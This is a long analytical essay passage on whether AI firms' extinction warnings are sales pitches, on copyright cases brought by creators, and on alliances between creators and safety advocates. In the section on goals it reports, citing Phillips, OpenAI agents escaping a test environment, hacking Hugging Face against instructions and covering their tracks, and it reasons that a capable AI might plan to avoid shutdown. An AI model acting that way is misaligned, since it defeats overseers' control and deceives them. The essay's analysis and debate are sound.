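The marketing argument fits investors better because they are buying a share of what a company may become. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market launches, and The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the companies are issuing their warnings while raising money at historic levels. This timing does not show that the warnings brought in the money. A company can also advertise its power without mentioning extinction, for instance by promising to cure cancer, so the argument needs a reason why a warning would attract investors more effectively.

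A warning would most likely work as advertising because it sounds honest. People discount a boast because they know why a company makes it, but an admission of danger seems to go against the company's interests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes this point about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches, and suggests that such a document may be "the best advertising money can't buy". System cards look like the compulsory list of side effects in a drug advertisement, but OpenAI published GPT-4's voluntarily.

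Fear can also favour one company over another. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares executives' talk of danger to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a tactic that got its name in the 1970s, and says that it helps to hold off regulators. The phrase became known as a description of IBM salespeople who frightened customers away from rival computers. Altman sounded somewhat like those salespeople in 2023, when he expressed concern about other developers who would not impose "some of the safety limits that we put on it", suggesting that AI is dangerous but OpenAI's is safer.

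In most trades, though, danger drives customers away. The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport complains that AI companies talk like this all the time, but it would also be a strange way to sell trucks. The warnings also give AI's opponents an argument. After Coxon's post, Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took the companies at their word and used their warnings against them. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both in Congress, want to ban the development of superintelligence permanently.

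A warning may therefore both excite investors and encourage a law that would ruin them. These critics do not measure which effect is larger. According to the caption to Seymour's essay, the warnings have not hurt business, but this does not show that they help it.

### Motive, effect and truth

Much of the quarrel comes from confusing why somebody gave a warning with what effect it has or whether it is true. In a post on X that Phillips quotes, Seymour judged truth and motive together, calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and saying that "techbros" had been making such claims for over a decade "as a PR game".

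Seymour's essay is more careful. In it, he says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say "in good faith", and he bases his argument instead on the effect of their words and on how language models work. Serazio concedes even more. "The risks can be real", he writes, and a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it to sell. Someone could accept his whole argument and still believe that AI is likely to kill everyone.

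AI companies may profit from warning that AI could cause human extinction, just as a roofer who warns of a leak profits from the repair. That is a good reason to check the warning, but it is very little evidence of whether the warning is true.

Defenders of the warnings often reply about motive too. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate PR stunt, because the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". If he means that the industry invented the story, the history refutes him. But a company can still use an old idea to advertise, so the history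 does not refute Serazio.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is some evidence that the warnings are sincere. If Marks is right, it is hard to argue that executives invented the fear for the public. But senior employees could be sincere and still be biased, because they usually own more of the company as well as knowing more about its models, and people find it easy to believe things that make their work important.

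Anyone who discounts Altman's alarm because of his job should also question the motives of people who say there is nothing to fear. Weiss-Blatt supports her case in Techdirt with quotations from two employees of Meta, which was developing its own AI and had an obvious interest in keeping regulation light. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion, and the other employee said that leading AI providers were taking safety very seriously.

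### How much a self-interested warning counts as evidence

Motives matter to someone who has to decide how seriously to take a warning but can't check the danger directly, because they affect how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is weak evidence of a fire, even though it also goes off in every fire.

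In this hypothetical example, a person initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything the person knows, the danger is real in 100 and unreal in 900. The table below counts the worlds in which the person would hear each kind of warning.

| Kind of warning | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Worlds with the warning (real / not real) | Belief afterwards |
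|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely either way | 60% | 60% | 60 / 540 | 10% |
| 1.5 times likelier if real | 60% | 40% | 60 / 360 | about 14% |
| Costly, 6 times likelier if real | 30% | 5% | 30 / 45 | 40% |

A company that warns only to sell will warn just as often when there is no danger. The person then hears the warning in 600 worlds, and the danger is real in 60 of them, so their belief in the danger stays at 10%. If the company is somewhat more likely to warn when it has found something frightening, their belief rises a little. A warning that requires a sacrifice is rarer whether or not the danger is real, but few people would make the sacrifice without a reason, so hearing one raises their belief a lot.

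The same calculation can be done with odds. A 10% belief that the danger is real means odds of 1 to 9. A warning that is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't multiplies the first number by six, giving odds of 6 to 9, or 40%.

Even if companies issued the warnings purely as marketing, that would only make the warnings worthless as evidence. Someone who put the risk at 10% for other reasons would still put it at 10%. To justify a lower estimate, a critic would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

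An AI company's extinction warning is mildly reassuring if companies with deadly products keep quiet while companies with harmless ones brag about danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a December 1953 meeting at which American cigarette executives, faced with scientific findings against smoking, decided to ask for more research. If a warning were half as likely when the danger was real as when it was not, hearing one would lower belief in the danger from 10% to about 5%. But a critic who argues this needs evidence that AI companies would go quiet if they found something truly alarming.

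It is hard to quantify how much evidence a real warning provides. A researcher who resigns to give one, as Coxon did, presumably gives up more than a chief executive who gives an interview, but nobody knows whether the right multiplier is six or two. Adding up warnings can also overstate the evidence, because a hundred colleagues who have read the same essays and seen the same test results provide much less of it than a hundred strangers who reached the same view independently.

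Phillips therefore cites sources outside the industry, including independent academics, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. They have less to gain, so their warnings should count for more. But Bailey was warning about the banking system, not extinction. As Phillips acknowledges, someone can find extinction implausible and still think that AI is far more dangerous than the critics say.

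People who can study the danger itself need this kind of reasoning much less. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but those who disagreed about extinction rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Knowing who pays LeCun or Yampolskiy would not help much in answering either question.

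Critics can find better support in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little to back them up, speculative calculations of tipping points, and definitions of AI that assume it will become conscious. This is a serious criticism of the academic literature, but weak arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is absent. They also ran their search in September 2024 and excluded work outside peer-reviewed journals, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.

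### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument is that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna list such harms, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and training data "stolen without compensation from the artists and authors who created them". They accuse company laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. In 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies are "saying 'look over here'", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that talk of apocalypse misdirects the industry's opponents as well as its regulators.

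Branko Marcetic makes a related complaint in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argues that overstating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people who don't understand it more likely to accept its mistakes. This harm doesn't depend on the public being distracted from other problems, so showing that nobody was distracted would not answer his complaint.

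Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument formally. They begin with four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
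- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The remaining premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that extinction warnings were the cause. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that many academics and politicians also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries too, and there they usually play risks down. Kayser-Bril would reply that this has changed, because "Big AI" floods the debate with possible future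 dangers, whereas cigarette companies spread doubt about a present one.

Swoboda and colleagues offer two counterexamples to the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate and biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company that wanted public discussion of danger would be unlikely to do. Swoboda and colleagues also cite lawmaking in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

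They also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since someone alarmed about extinction may start to notice other problems with AI. They accept some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, could be a priority for addressing present harms but do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Overall, they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

Their analysis is good at finding missing steps, but the verdict relies heavily on a few examples. Newsom is only one governor, and even if attention to present harm grew over these years, it could have grown faster without the warnings. Testing that requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with people who have not, as experiments on distraction try to do. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. An outsider might reasonably trust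 the verdict a little less because of this, but anyone can check the examples.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) side with the critics. They use the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, in which a person honestly trying to reach an understanding claims that a statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is appropriate under shared norms. If any of these claims fails, listeners can reject the statement as strategic, meaning that the speaker is trying to influence them by something other than a better argument. Westerstrand and colleagues think the way people talk about a technology shapes what others fund and build, so talk of extinction risks moving money and attention from existing systems to hypothetical ones.

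This influence is subtler than the kind Swoboda and colleagues look for. If extinction became the standard example of an AI problem, a researcher might never propose a study of artists' pay, and counting bills would not reveal that. Westerstrand and colleagues give reasons to expect such distraction but do not measure whether it happens.

They are less convincing on whether the danger is real. They argue that the matter of the brain alone cannot explain consciousness and intelligence, so the hope of building them out of other matter is confused. That may be right about consciousness, but an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious. Swoboda and colleagues cite a case in which researchers took a system designed to invent medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

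### Does a language model have goals?

Seymour also argues in Jacobin that a language model has no internal goals "any more than a thermostat or a motion detector does". If correct, this would undermine the warnings even if the people giving them were honest. In his account, a model is a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life or continuous existence. Researchers who speak of its goals are adopting the "intentional stance", a philosopher's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do.

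Seymour accepts saying that an AI has a goal as a figure of speech. He objects to treating that imagined goal as a real cause that produces further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. He thinks the argument that AI could cause extinction depends on this mistake.

He is right that talk of goals can mislead. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4's system card gives an alarming account of the model but omits the testers' prompts and interventions. If the testers supplied the crucial steps, the account is better evidence of their goals than of the model's.

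But the thermostat example weakens Seymour's argument. A thermostat has no inner life, yet turning up its setting makes the boiler come on. A chess program can likewise take an opponent's queen without longing to win. In the argument about loss of control, "goal" only has to mean something in a system that steers its actions towards an outcome, even when obstacles get in the way.

Further goals can then arise from ordinary planning. A program that plans a trip to Rome will include getting to the airport, though it has no feelings about airports. In the same way, a capable enough AI could include avoiding shutdown in its plans.

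The description of a model as a fixed function is accurate but incomplete. A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. But an AI agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly, each time giving it a record of what it has done so far and what happened as a result. This changing input is enough for a fixed function to carry out a long plan.

Phillips describes OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026, cooperated with one another, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. People had explicitly told them not to go online. The agents' actions had real effects on another company's computers, whatever one calls the thing that steered them.

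The agents may have been pursuing the task their testers gave them, with no regard for the rules, so the episode does not show that they had aims of their own which they would have carried into the next job. Seymour could more easily defend a narrower claim, that today's models lack stable goals that last from one use to the next and that an AI would probably need such goals to take power from people. Researchers can test whether a model has such goals by checking whether it pursues the same end in very different situations and resists attempts to change it. The answer could differ for each new model, so Seymour is wrong to infer it from the fact that something is a language model.

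## Where the two accounts of AI conflict, and the debate over an alliance

The safety advocates' case depends on the premise that AI is powerful or soon will be. If AI never plans better than people do, it hardly matters that nobody knows how to control a system that could.

Creators often assume nearly the opposite, that AI can only recombine the work companies took to train it. They often rely on this assumption when they claim that AI output is worthless, though their complaint about consent doesn't depend on it.

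A creator who says that AI "only recombines" may mean that a model pastes together pieces of existing works and so could never do anything new, which contradicts the safety advocates. Or the creator may mean that a model owes everything it can do to people's work. Safety advocates can accept this, because abilities learned from people can still be dangerous. A safe-breaker also learns from other people, and a new combination of old techniques may be enough to open the safe.

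The table below sets out what each side needs to be true. Some of the creators' answers depend on which complaint they are making.

| Question | What the creators' case needs | What the safety case needs | How the claims relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did companies take work without permission? | Yes | Nothing either way | Compatible |
| Is AI's output any good now? | No, if the complaint is that it is worthless; nothing either way, if the complaint is theft | Only that AI is improving | Different emphasis |
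| Could AI come to outdo people at nearly everything? | No, if the complaint is that it can only recombine | Yes | Contradiction |
| Are extinction warnings a sales pitch? | Yes, for the marketing argument | That the danger is real, whoever profits from saying so | Contradiction only if critics also call the danger unreal |
| Will employers replace people with AI? | Yes, even if the work gets worse | Not essential, though very capable AI probably would replace them | Agreement on the outcome, not the cause |
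| Can people still refuse or stop AI? | Yes, by boycott, contract or lawsuit | Yes, by law or treaty | Agreement |
| Should AI companies decide for everyone? | No | No | Agreement |

### What each side loses by borrowing the other's words

If an illustrators' union told its members that AI would soon outdo people at nearly everything, some members would retrain, and some clients would start using AI before their competitors did. The union would also be repeating what AI companies tell investors. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow says the pitch is that AI will be able to do your job, and that when your boss fires you, he will keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company.

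But a technology can be powerful without being unstoppable. Hollywood's writers took AI seriously in 2023 and won limits on it. Safety advocates also need people to believe that AI can be stopped, since campaigning for a treaty would otherwise be pointless.

Admitting that AI is powerful does weaken a boycott. A publisher loses nothing by refusing a useless product, but may lose business to rivals by refusing one that halves costs. A law or an industry-wide contract avoids this problem by binding the rivals too. So a creator who comes to agree with the safety advocates about AI's power has a reason to put more effort into contracts and laws, and less into personal refusal.

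Safety advocates would probably lose more by borrowing creators' words. Someone who calls ChatGPT a plagiarism machine to win over artists will then have trouble explaining how its successors could take over the world. Officials who think AI merely copies existing work are likely to write rules only about copying. Safety advocates can avoid this problem by saying that companies trained their models on work taken without permission, a criticism that doesn't imply the models have limited abilities.

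### Learning and copying in court

Word choice can matter a great deal in copyright cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending, most of them about training. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours a defendant whose use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely stand in for the original.

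Saying that a model "learns" from books makes training sound transformative, because someone who learns from a book is not selling copies of it. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) describes how this comparison backfired on the writers who sued Anthropic. They argued that training the company's model was like training a person to read and write, and that authors should therefore be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup replied, "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts", and said it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they drew on a book. When the writers complained that AI would produce a mass of competing works, he said that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he found that training was "quintessentially transformative" and a fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated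 books was not fair use.

Safety advocates who say that models learn probably do creators little extra harm in court, because AI companies already compare training to human learning. Smit also quotes President Trump making the comparison in a 2025 speech. The comparison doesn't settle the legal question, either. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* notes that the Office rejected it in 2025 because fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn, such as copying a whole textbook to study from it.

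Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria criticized the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over how it trained its Llama models. Chhabria wrote that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate "countless competing works" in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He agreed that Meta's use was transformative, but said market harm matters more.

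The authors argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, which is close to calling it a plagiarism machine. Chhabria called this argument a clear loser because Llama could not reproduce enough of their text to matter. He thought they might have won by arguing that Meta had built something that could flood the market with similar books, but they hardly made that argument and offered no evidence for it, so Meta won. In his view, creators' best legal argument depends on AI being good enough to compete with them.

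Evidence that AI is capable can also support authors' claims for payment. In his order, Chhabria quotes a Meta employee who said that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and cites Meta's estimate that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Authors who call the product worthless can't easily use such figures to show what their books contributed.

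This exposes creators to the accusation of hype that critics usually make against AI companies. In *Don't Rewrite Copyright Over AI Hype* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that defends training as fair use, told courts to be wary of AI hype. The EFF was referring to rights holders' claims about "an imagined flood of AI-generated works". It compared these claims to the film industry's panic over video recorders and to the composer John Philip Sousa's 1906 prediction that the player piano and gramophone would destroy composition. These examples show that such fears can be wrong, but a judge still needs evidence about what AI is doing to the market for books.

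Some rights holders describe AI as both a copier and something formidable. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* rejects Alsup's analogy because of generative AI's "super-human ability" to "memorize and regurgitate works". The two descriptions are consistent, since a photocopier also copies better than any person can, but that ability is no reason to fear that a machine will plan against people.

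Creators would be unwise to stop calling AI a "copying machine," because the description has legal uses. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these cases, explain that if the law treats a model's weights as containing a copy of a song or book, making the model may infringe copyright even if nobody asks it for the text. Each further copy of the model may infringe too. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases* points out that the English claimant had not argued that the model contained any specific work. Lemley and Cooper warn that words such as "memory" and "storage" both explain these systems and mislead people about them.

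The claim that a model acts independently can even help creators in a dispute over whether anyone owns an AI-made picture. Wolters Kluwer describes the case of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose maker called the image generator Midjourney merely an assistive tool. The US Copyright Office replied that Midjourney generates images unpredictably, not under the user's control, and refused copyright in the individual pictures. Anyone can copy a picture that has no copyright, so businesses have a reason to keep hiring artists.

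Creators can also win without arguing about how clever AI is. In September 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries written by Westlaw's editors to train a competing legal research service. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" and the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court looked at what Ross was selling and whom it competed with. Ross's service returned passages from court opinions and did not write new text, so chatbot makers can argue that their case is different.

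### How bad AI can still take jobs

AI can take creators' jobs even if its work is worse, because employers choose what is most profitable. This explains the seeming contradiction when creators say that AI is worthless and also that it will take their jobs. In a hypothetical example, a magazine pays an illustrator $500 for a cover that helps it earn $800, for a profit of $300. An AI cover costs $5 and is so much worse that the magazine earns only $400, but the profit is $395, so the magazine replaces the illustrator. An employer gains from switching whenever it saves more money than it loses in income.

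The AI cover in this example is bad, but it makes money, so it isn't worthless as a product. "Worthless" is a fair judgment of it as art, but creators who mean that the cover is bad would be easier to understand if they said so.

An employer can also use AI to get more work out of one person. In an example on Doctorow's site, Pluralistic, a single freelance writer had to produce a large summer reading guide that would normally have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow argues that nobody could have done it without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. He calls such a worker a "reverse centaur", a person who serves a machine that should be serving them. The publisher could accept a worse guide, so the AI did not have to be as good as the missing staff.

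How much bad work an employer can sell depends on what customers care about. Chhabria suggested that AI could seriously damage the market for typical romance and spy novels, and for lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but perhaps not for Robert Caro's famous one. He was unsure about memoirs, because people read them for who wrote them. If he is right, a well-known novelist could sincerely see no threat from AI while a writer of typical thrillers loses most of their income.

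This also means that creators' losses give safety advocates only weak evidence that superintelligence is near. An illustrator who loses commissions to a crude image generator has suffered real harm, but a tool can cause that harm just by being cheap and tolerable.

### The case against an alliance

Since the ArtStation protest in December 2022, safety advocates have argued among themselves about whether to work with creators. The best-known argument against doing so, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (Barnett, 2022), appeared that same month. Barnett called the artists and their supporters "neo-luddites" after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

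Barnett was sympathetic to slowing AI down, but he said that its progress depends mainly on computing power, data and better algorithms, not on a single factor that anyone can control. If a law blocks only one of these, the others keep advancing, and lifting the restriction later could cause a sudden and dangerous jump. A bad law might also be hard to replace with a better one. He therefore warned against backing artists' policies merely because they were "better than nothing".

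Restrictions on data worried him most. If Congress allowed training only on very permissively licensed work, he wrote, talking to a model might feel like talking to "a person from over 95 years ago", because most newer work would still be in copyright. Researchers might also lack the data they needed to make AI safe. He preferred to cite the risk of extinction openly when asking for regulation, because he thought this was more honest and more likely to produce suitable laws. He also admitted that he disliked the artists' cause itself, and thought that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable.

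Several people who replied to the post said Barnett was attacking a position that nobody held, and that safety advocates could support one of the artists' demands without adopting all of them. One person pointed out that the artists mostly wanted developers to ask first or pay, and to be as careful with art as they already were with recorded music. Another argued that a strong restriction on data would clearly slow AI down, while any harm to safety research was speculative. Someone else suggested judging a rule by whether it slows safety research more than it slows risky research. Barnett answered that he mainly wanted people to be careful and was not asking anyone to refuse to work with artists.

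Barnett's general point about choosing rules carefully is sound, but his example looks weaker than it did in 2022. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, because the companies would find a way to pay for what they needed. Barnett also made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, calling it "desperate, but sensible" in that case to join friendly groups and help them pass imperfect laws. Coxon warns about the end of the decade, which is within five years, so people who believe the warning can accept Barnett's reasoning and still want the alliance.

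Another objection is that an alliance might rest on a misunderstanding. The researcher Andrew Critch calls such alliances "conflationary". The introduction to his series, *Conflationary Alliances*, uses "justice" as an example. People mean different things by justice, but they all think it is good, so they can campaign for it together. Clarifying what each of them means would improve their thinking but might break up the campaign. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) applies the idea to the word "consciousness".

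"Stop AI" could easily become such a slogan. An artist may want companies to withdraw image generators, while a safety advocate may want them to stop training more powerful models and not care about the generators. The two could march together for months without noticing the difference. If the companies then offered artists generous licences, many artists could reasonably accept, and the safety advocates would lose their allies without having gained anything. Critch does not condemn all such alliances, but he says he tries not to build one unless he is willing to acknowledge openly that people mean different things by the slogan.

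Some safety advocates have the more basic worry that a coalition that wins support by talking about other issues might be large and still be unable to ask for the measures they think would help. Those measures, such as an international halt to the most advanced AI development, are so drastic that politicians will probably not adopt them without understanding the reasons for them.

### A coalition that takes no position on AI art

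Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a way around the misunderstanding in *Keep the Coalition Large*, published online alongside their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well, arguing that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". They refused because they want a coalition to ban superintelligence that includes people with every view of AI art, drones and self-driving cars. They encourage people to work on those issues separately, but say that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

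They compare this to the Cold War. East and West each considered the other a terrible threat but agreed that nuclear war would be worse. That was enough for them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

A coalition with a narrow demand like this can't easily become a conflationary alliance, since everyone who joins knows what they are asking for. Creators can also join and go on calling AI art theft. But the coalition offers them nothing unless they already fear superintelligence. The Americans and the Soviets had reason to sign nuclear treaties because both believed the weapons were real, and a creator who thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch has no such reason to join.

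The narrow approach could still work for a creator who is unsure. Someone who puts the danger at 5% may think a ban is worth supporting, as long as they don't have to defend AI art or stop criticizing AI companies.

### Paying for creators' lawsuits

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who was in touch with creators, data workers and others organising against AI companies, drafted a plan for a funder to support legal action that creators already wanted against companies that had scraped books, art and photographs without consent. Creators had by then filed six class-action lawsuits in the United States, but Ellen thought the case would be stronger in the European Union, where nobody had yet sued.

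Ellen argued that enforcing existing laws would be quicker than waiting for new ones. AI companies can lobby to weaken a bill, but in court they can only defend themselves. The model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that fought new coal plants one by one over any legal violations it could find. Ellen also hoped that unconditional funding would ease the conflict with AI ethics researchers, who had been supporting creators on small budgets.

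Other safety advocates raised several objections:

- If companies paid creators fairly, the creators might be satisfied, but the danger of extinction would remain.
- Lawsuits and appeals take years, and AI might become dangerous sooner.
- A lost case can set a precedent that makes later cases harder.
- Suing AI companies could alienate employees who sympathise with safety advocates.

One supporter of an alliance answered with an analogy about a coal plant. An environmental group wants to stop the plant because of its carbon emissions, while the people who live nearby want to protect their view. A lawsuit by the residents would delay the developer and cost it money, so the supporter argued that the group would be foolish not to help them.

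The comparison is good, but it also shows how the plan could fail. The group gains only if the lawsuit stops the plant or delays it for a long time. If the developer can pay the neighbours for their lost view and keep building, the emissions continue. Ellen replied that creators want companies to ask for their consent, not just pay them. That is true of many of them, but a large company might still be able to afford the price of their consent.

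### Starting with everyday concerns

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates should begin with what already worries people, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city known for its protests. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people onto the streets. He called everyday harms the "symptoms" and said the disease was a group of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power.

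*We are fighting a shared battle* makes a similar argument, tracing both present and possible future harms to the power of AI companies. Creators can accept this without believing in superintelligence, because many of them already see studios and technology companies as the problem. But the argument doesn't cover the whole danger, since a government laboratory could also build a system that it failed to control. Someone who joined the movement only to restrain billionaires might be satisfied by public ownership of the same technology.

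The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he fears an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's complaints and ends up dropping the issue of extinction. He also thinks safety advocates' best asset is their credibility as experts, which a clumsy popular movement could ruin. John Sherman's case offers some evidence for this second worry. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after little more than two weeks because clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language, but he still argues for reaching people through their own concerns, and told Transformer that safety advocates who won't do so are "not getting anywhere".

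Members of an omnicause also have to agree on what they want. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners disagree about many things but share the goal of limiting warming, while little connects striking Hollywood writers with people who object to a data centre or researchers who study the singularity. "Make AI companies accountable" might unite them, but it is vague enough to become another conflationary alliance. A promise to support each other on specific bills would be less inspiring but easier to keep.

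### Which of the creators' demands would slow frontier AI?

Any such bargain depends on what each side's demands would do for the other. The table below gives the likely effect of some common demands by creators and their supporters. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems, the ones safety advocates most want to slow down.

| Demand | Likely effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made work | Almost none, though many safety advocates support them |
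| Contract limits on AI scripts and digital replicas | Almost none |
| No copyright in AI output | Small, since it makes AI films and pictures less profitable but does little to affect coding or research |
| Disclosure of training data | Little direct delay, but it would make lawsuits easier |
| Making models "forget" a work on request | Small, and mostly a burden on models already in use |
| Payment for training | Higher costs, which the largest companies can probably meet |
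| Consent before training, strictly enforced | Possibly large, if companies can't get enough licences |

Most campaigning by creators has focused on consent and payment. Nearly 1,000 artists signed a newspaper advertisement calling generative AI "theft — plain and simple", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, which is critical of the campaign. The campaign wanted companies to negotiate licences and did not ask them to stop building AI.

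How much a licensing requirement would slow AI depends on how hard licences are to get. Meta's experience suggests that they are hard to get for books. According to Chhabria's order, the company discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then found that the necessary rights were generally held by individual authors rather than publishers, and that no organisation could license them on behalf of all authors.

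Lawyers are arguing about the same question in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. Copyright Alliance (2026), on the creators' side, told the court that robust markets for training licences already exist. If so, a victory for creators would mostly lead to more licensing deals. The law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argued that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible and that training is fair use. Copyright would therefore cause the long delay that some safety advocates want only if Sag is right about licensing and the court rejects his conclusion about fair use.

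EFF warns in another article that private licences would entrench the richest and earliest companies, because small developers and non-profits could not afford them. That might leave fewer companies racing to build the most powerful systems, which some safety advocates would welcome, but it would also strengthen the companies that both creators and safety advocates want to restrain.

Safety advocates' main demand, a ban on training systems more powerful than today's, would do just as little for most creators, because existing image generators, chatbots and music generators would keep running. An illustrator who has already lost clients to one of them would still need consent rules, pay or a union contract.

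## How AI companies have acted on their own warnings

Critics ask why anyone who thought a product might kill everybody would keep building it. Defenders of AI companies point to models that the companies held back. A company's actions are evidence of its motives only if sincere and cynical companies would act differently. The table below shows where their actions should differ.

| | If the warnings are marketing | If the alarm is sincere |
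|---|---|---|
| When companies warn | Around product launches and share sales | At other times too, and in private |
| What the warning costs them | Nothing much | Revenue, time or a lead over rivals |
| What they do about binding rules | Praise regulation in general and fight particular bills | Back bills that would restrict them |

People who sincerely fear AI may still want to get rich, and a cynical company may withhold a faulty product to avoid lawsuits, so much of what AI companies do is consistent with either sincere warnings or hype.

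### GPT-2 and Altman's call for licences

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time and watched for abuse. In November it published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then newspapers had made GPT-2 famous as the AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

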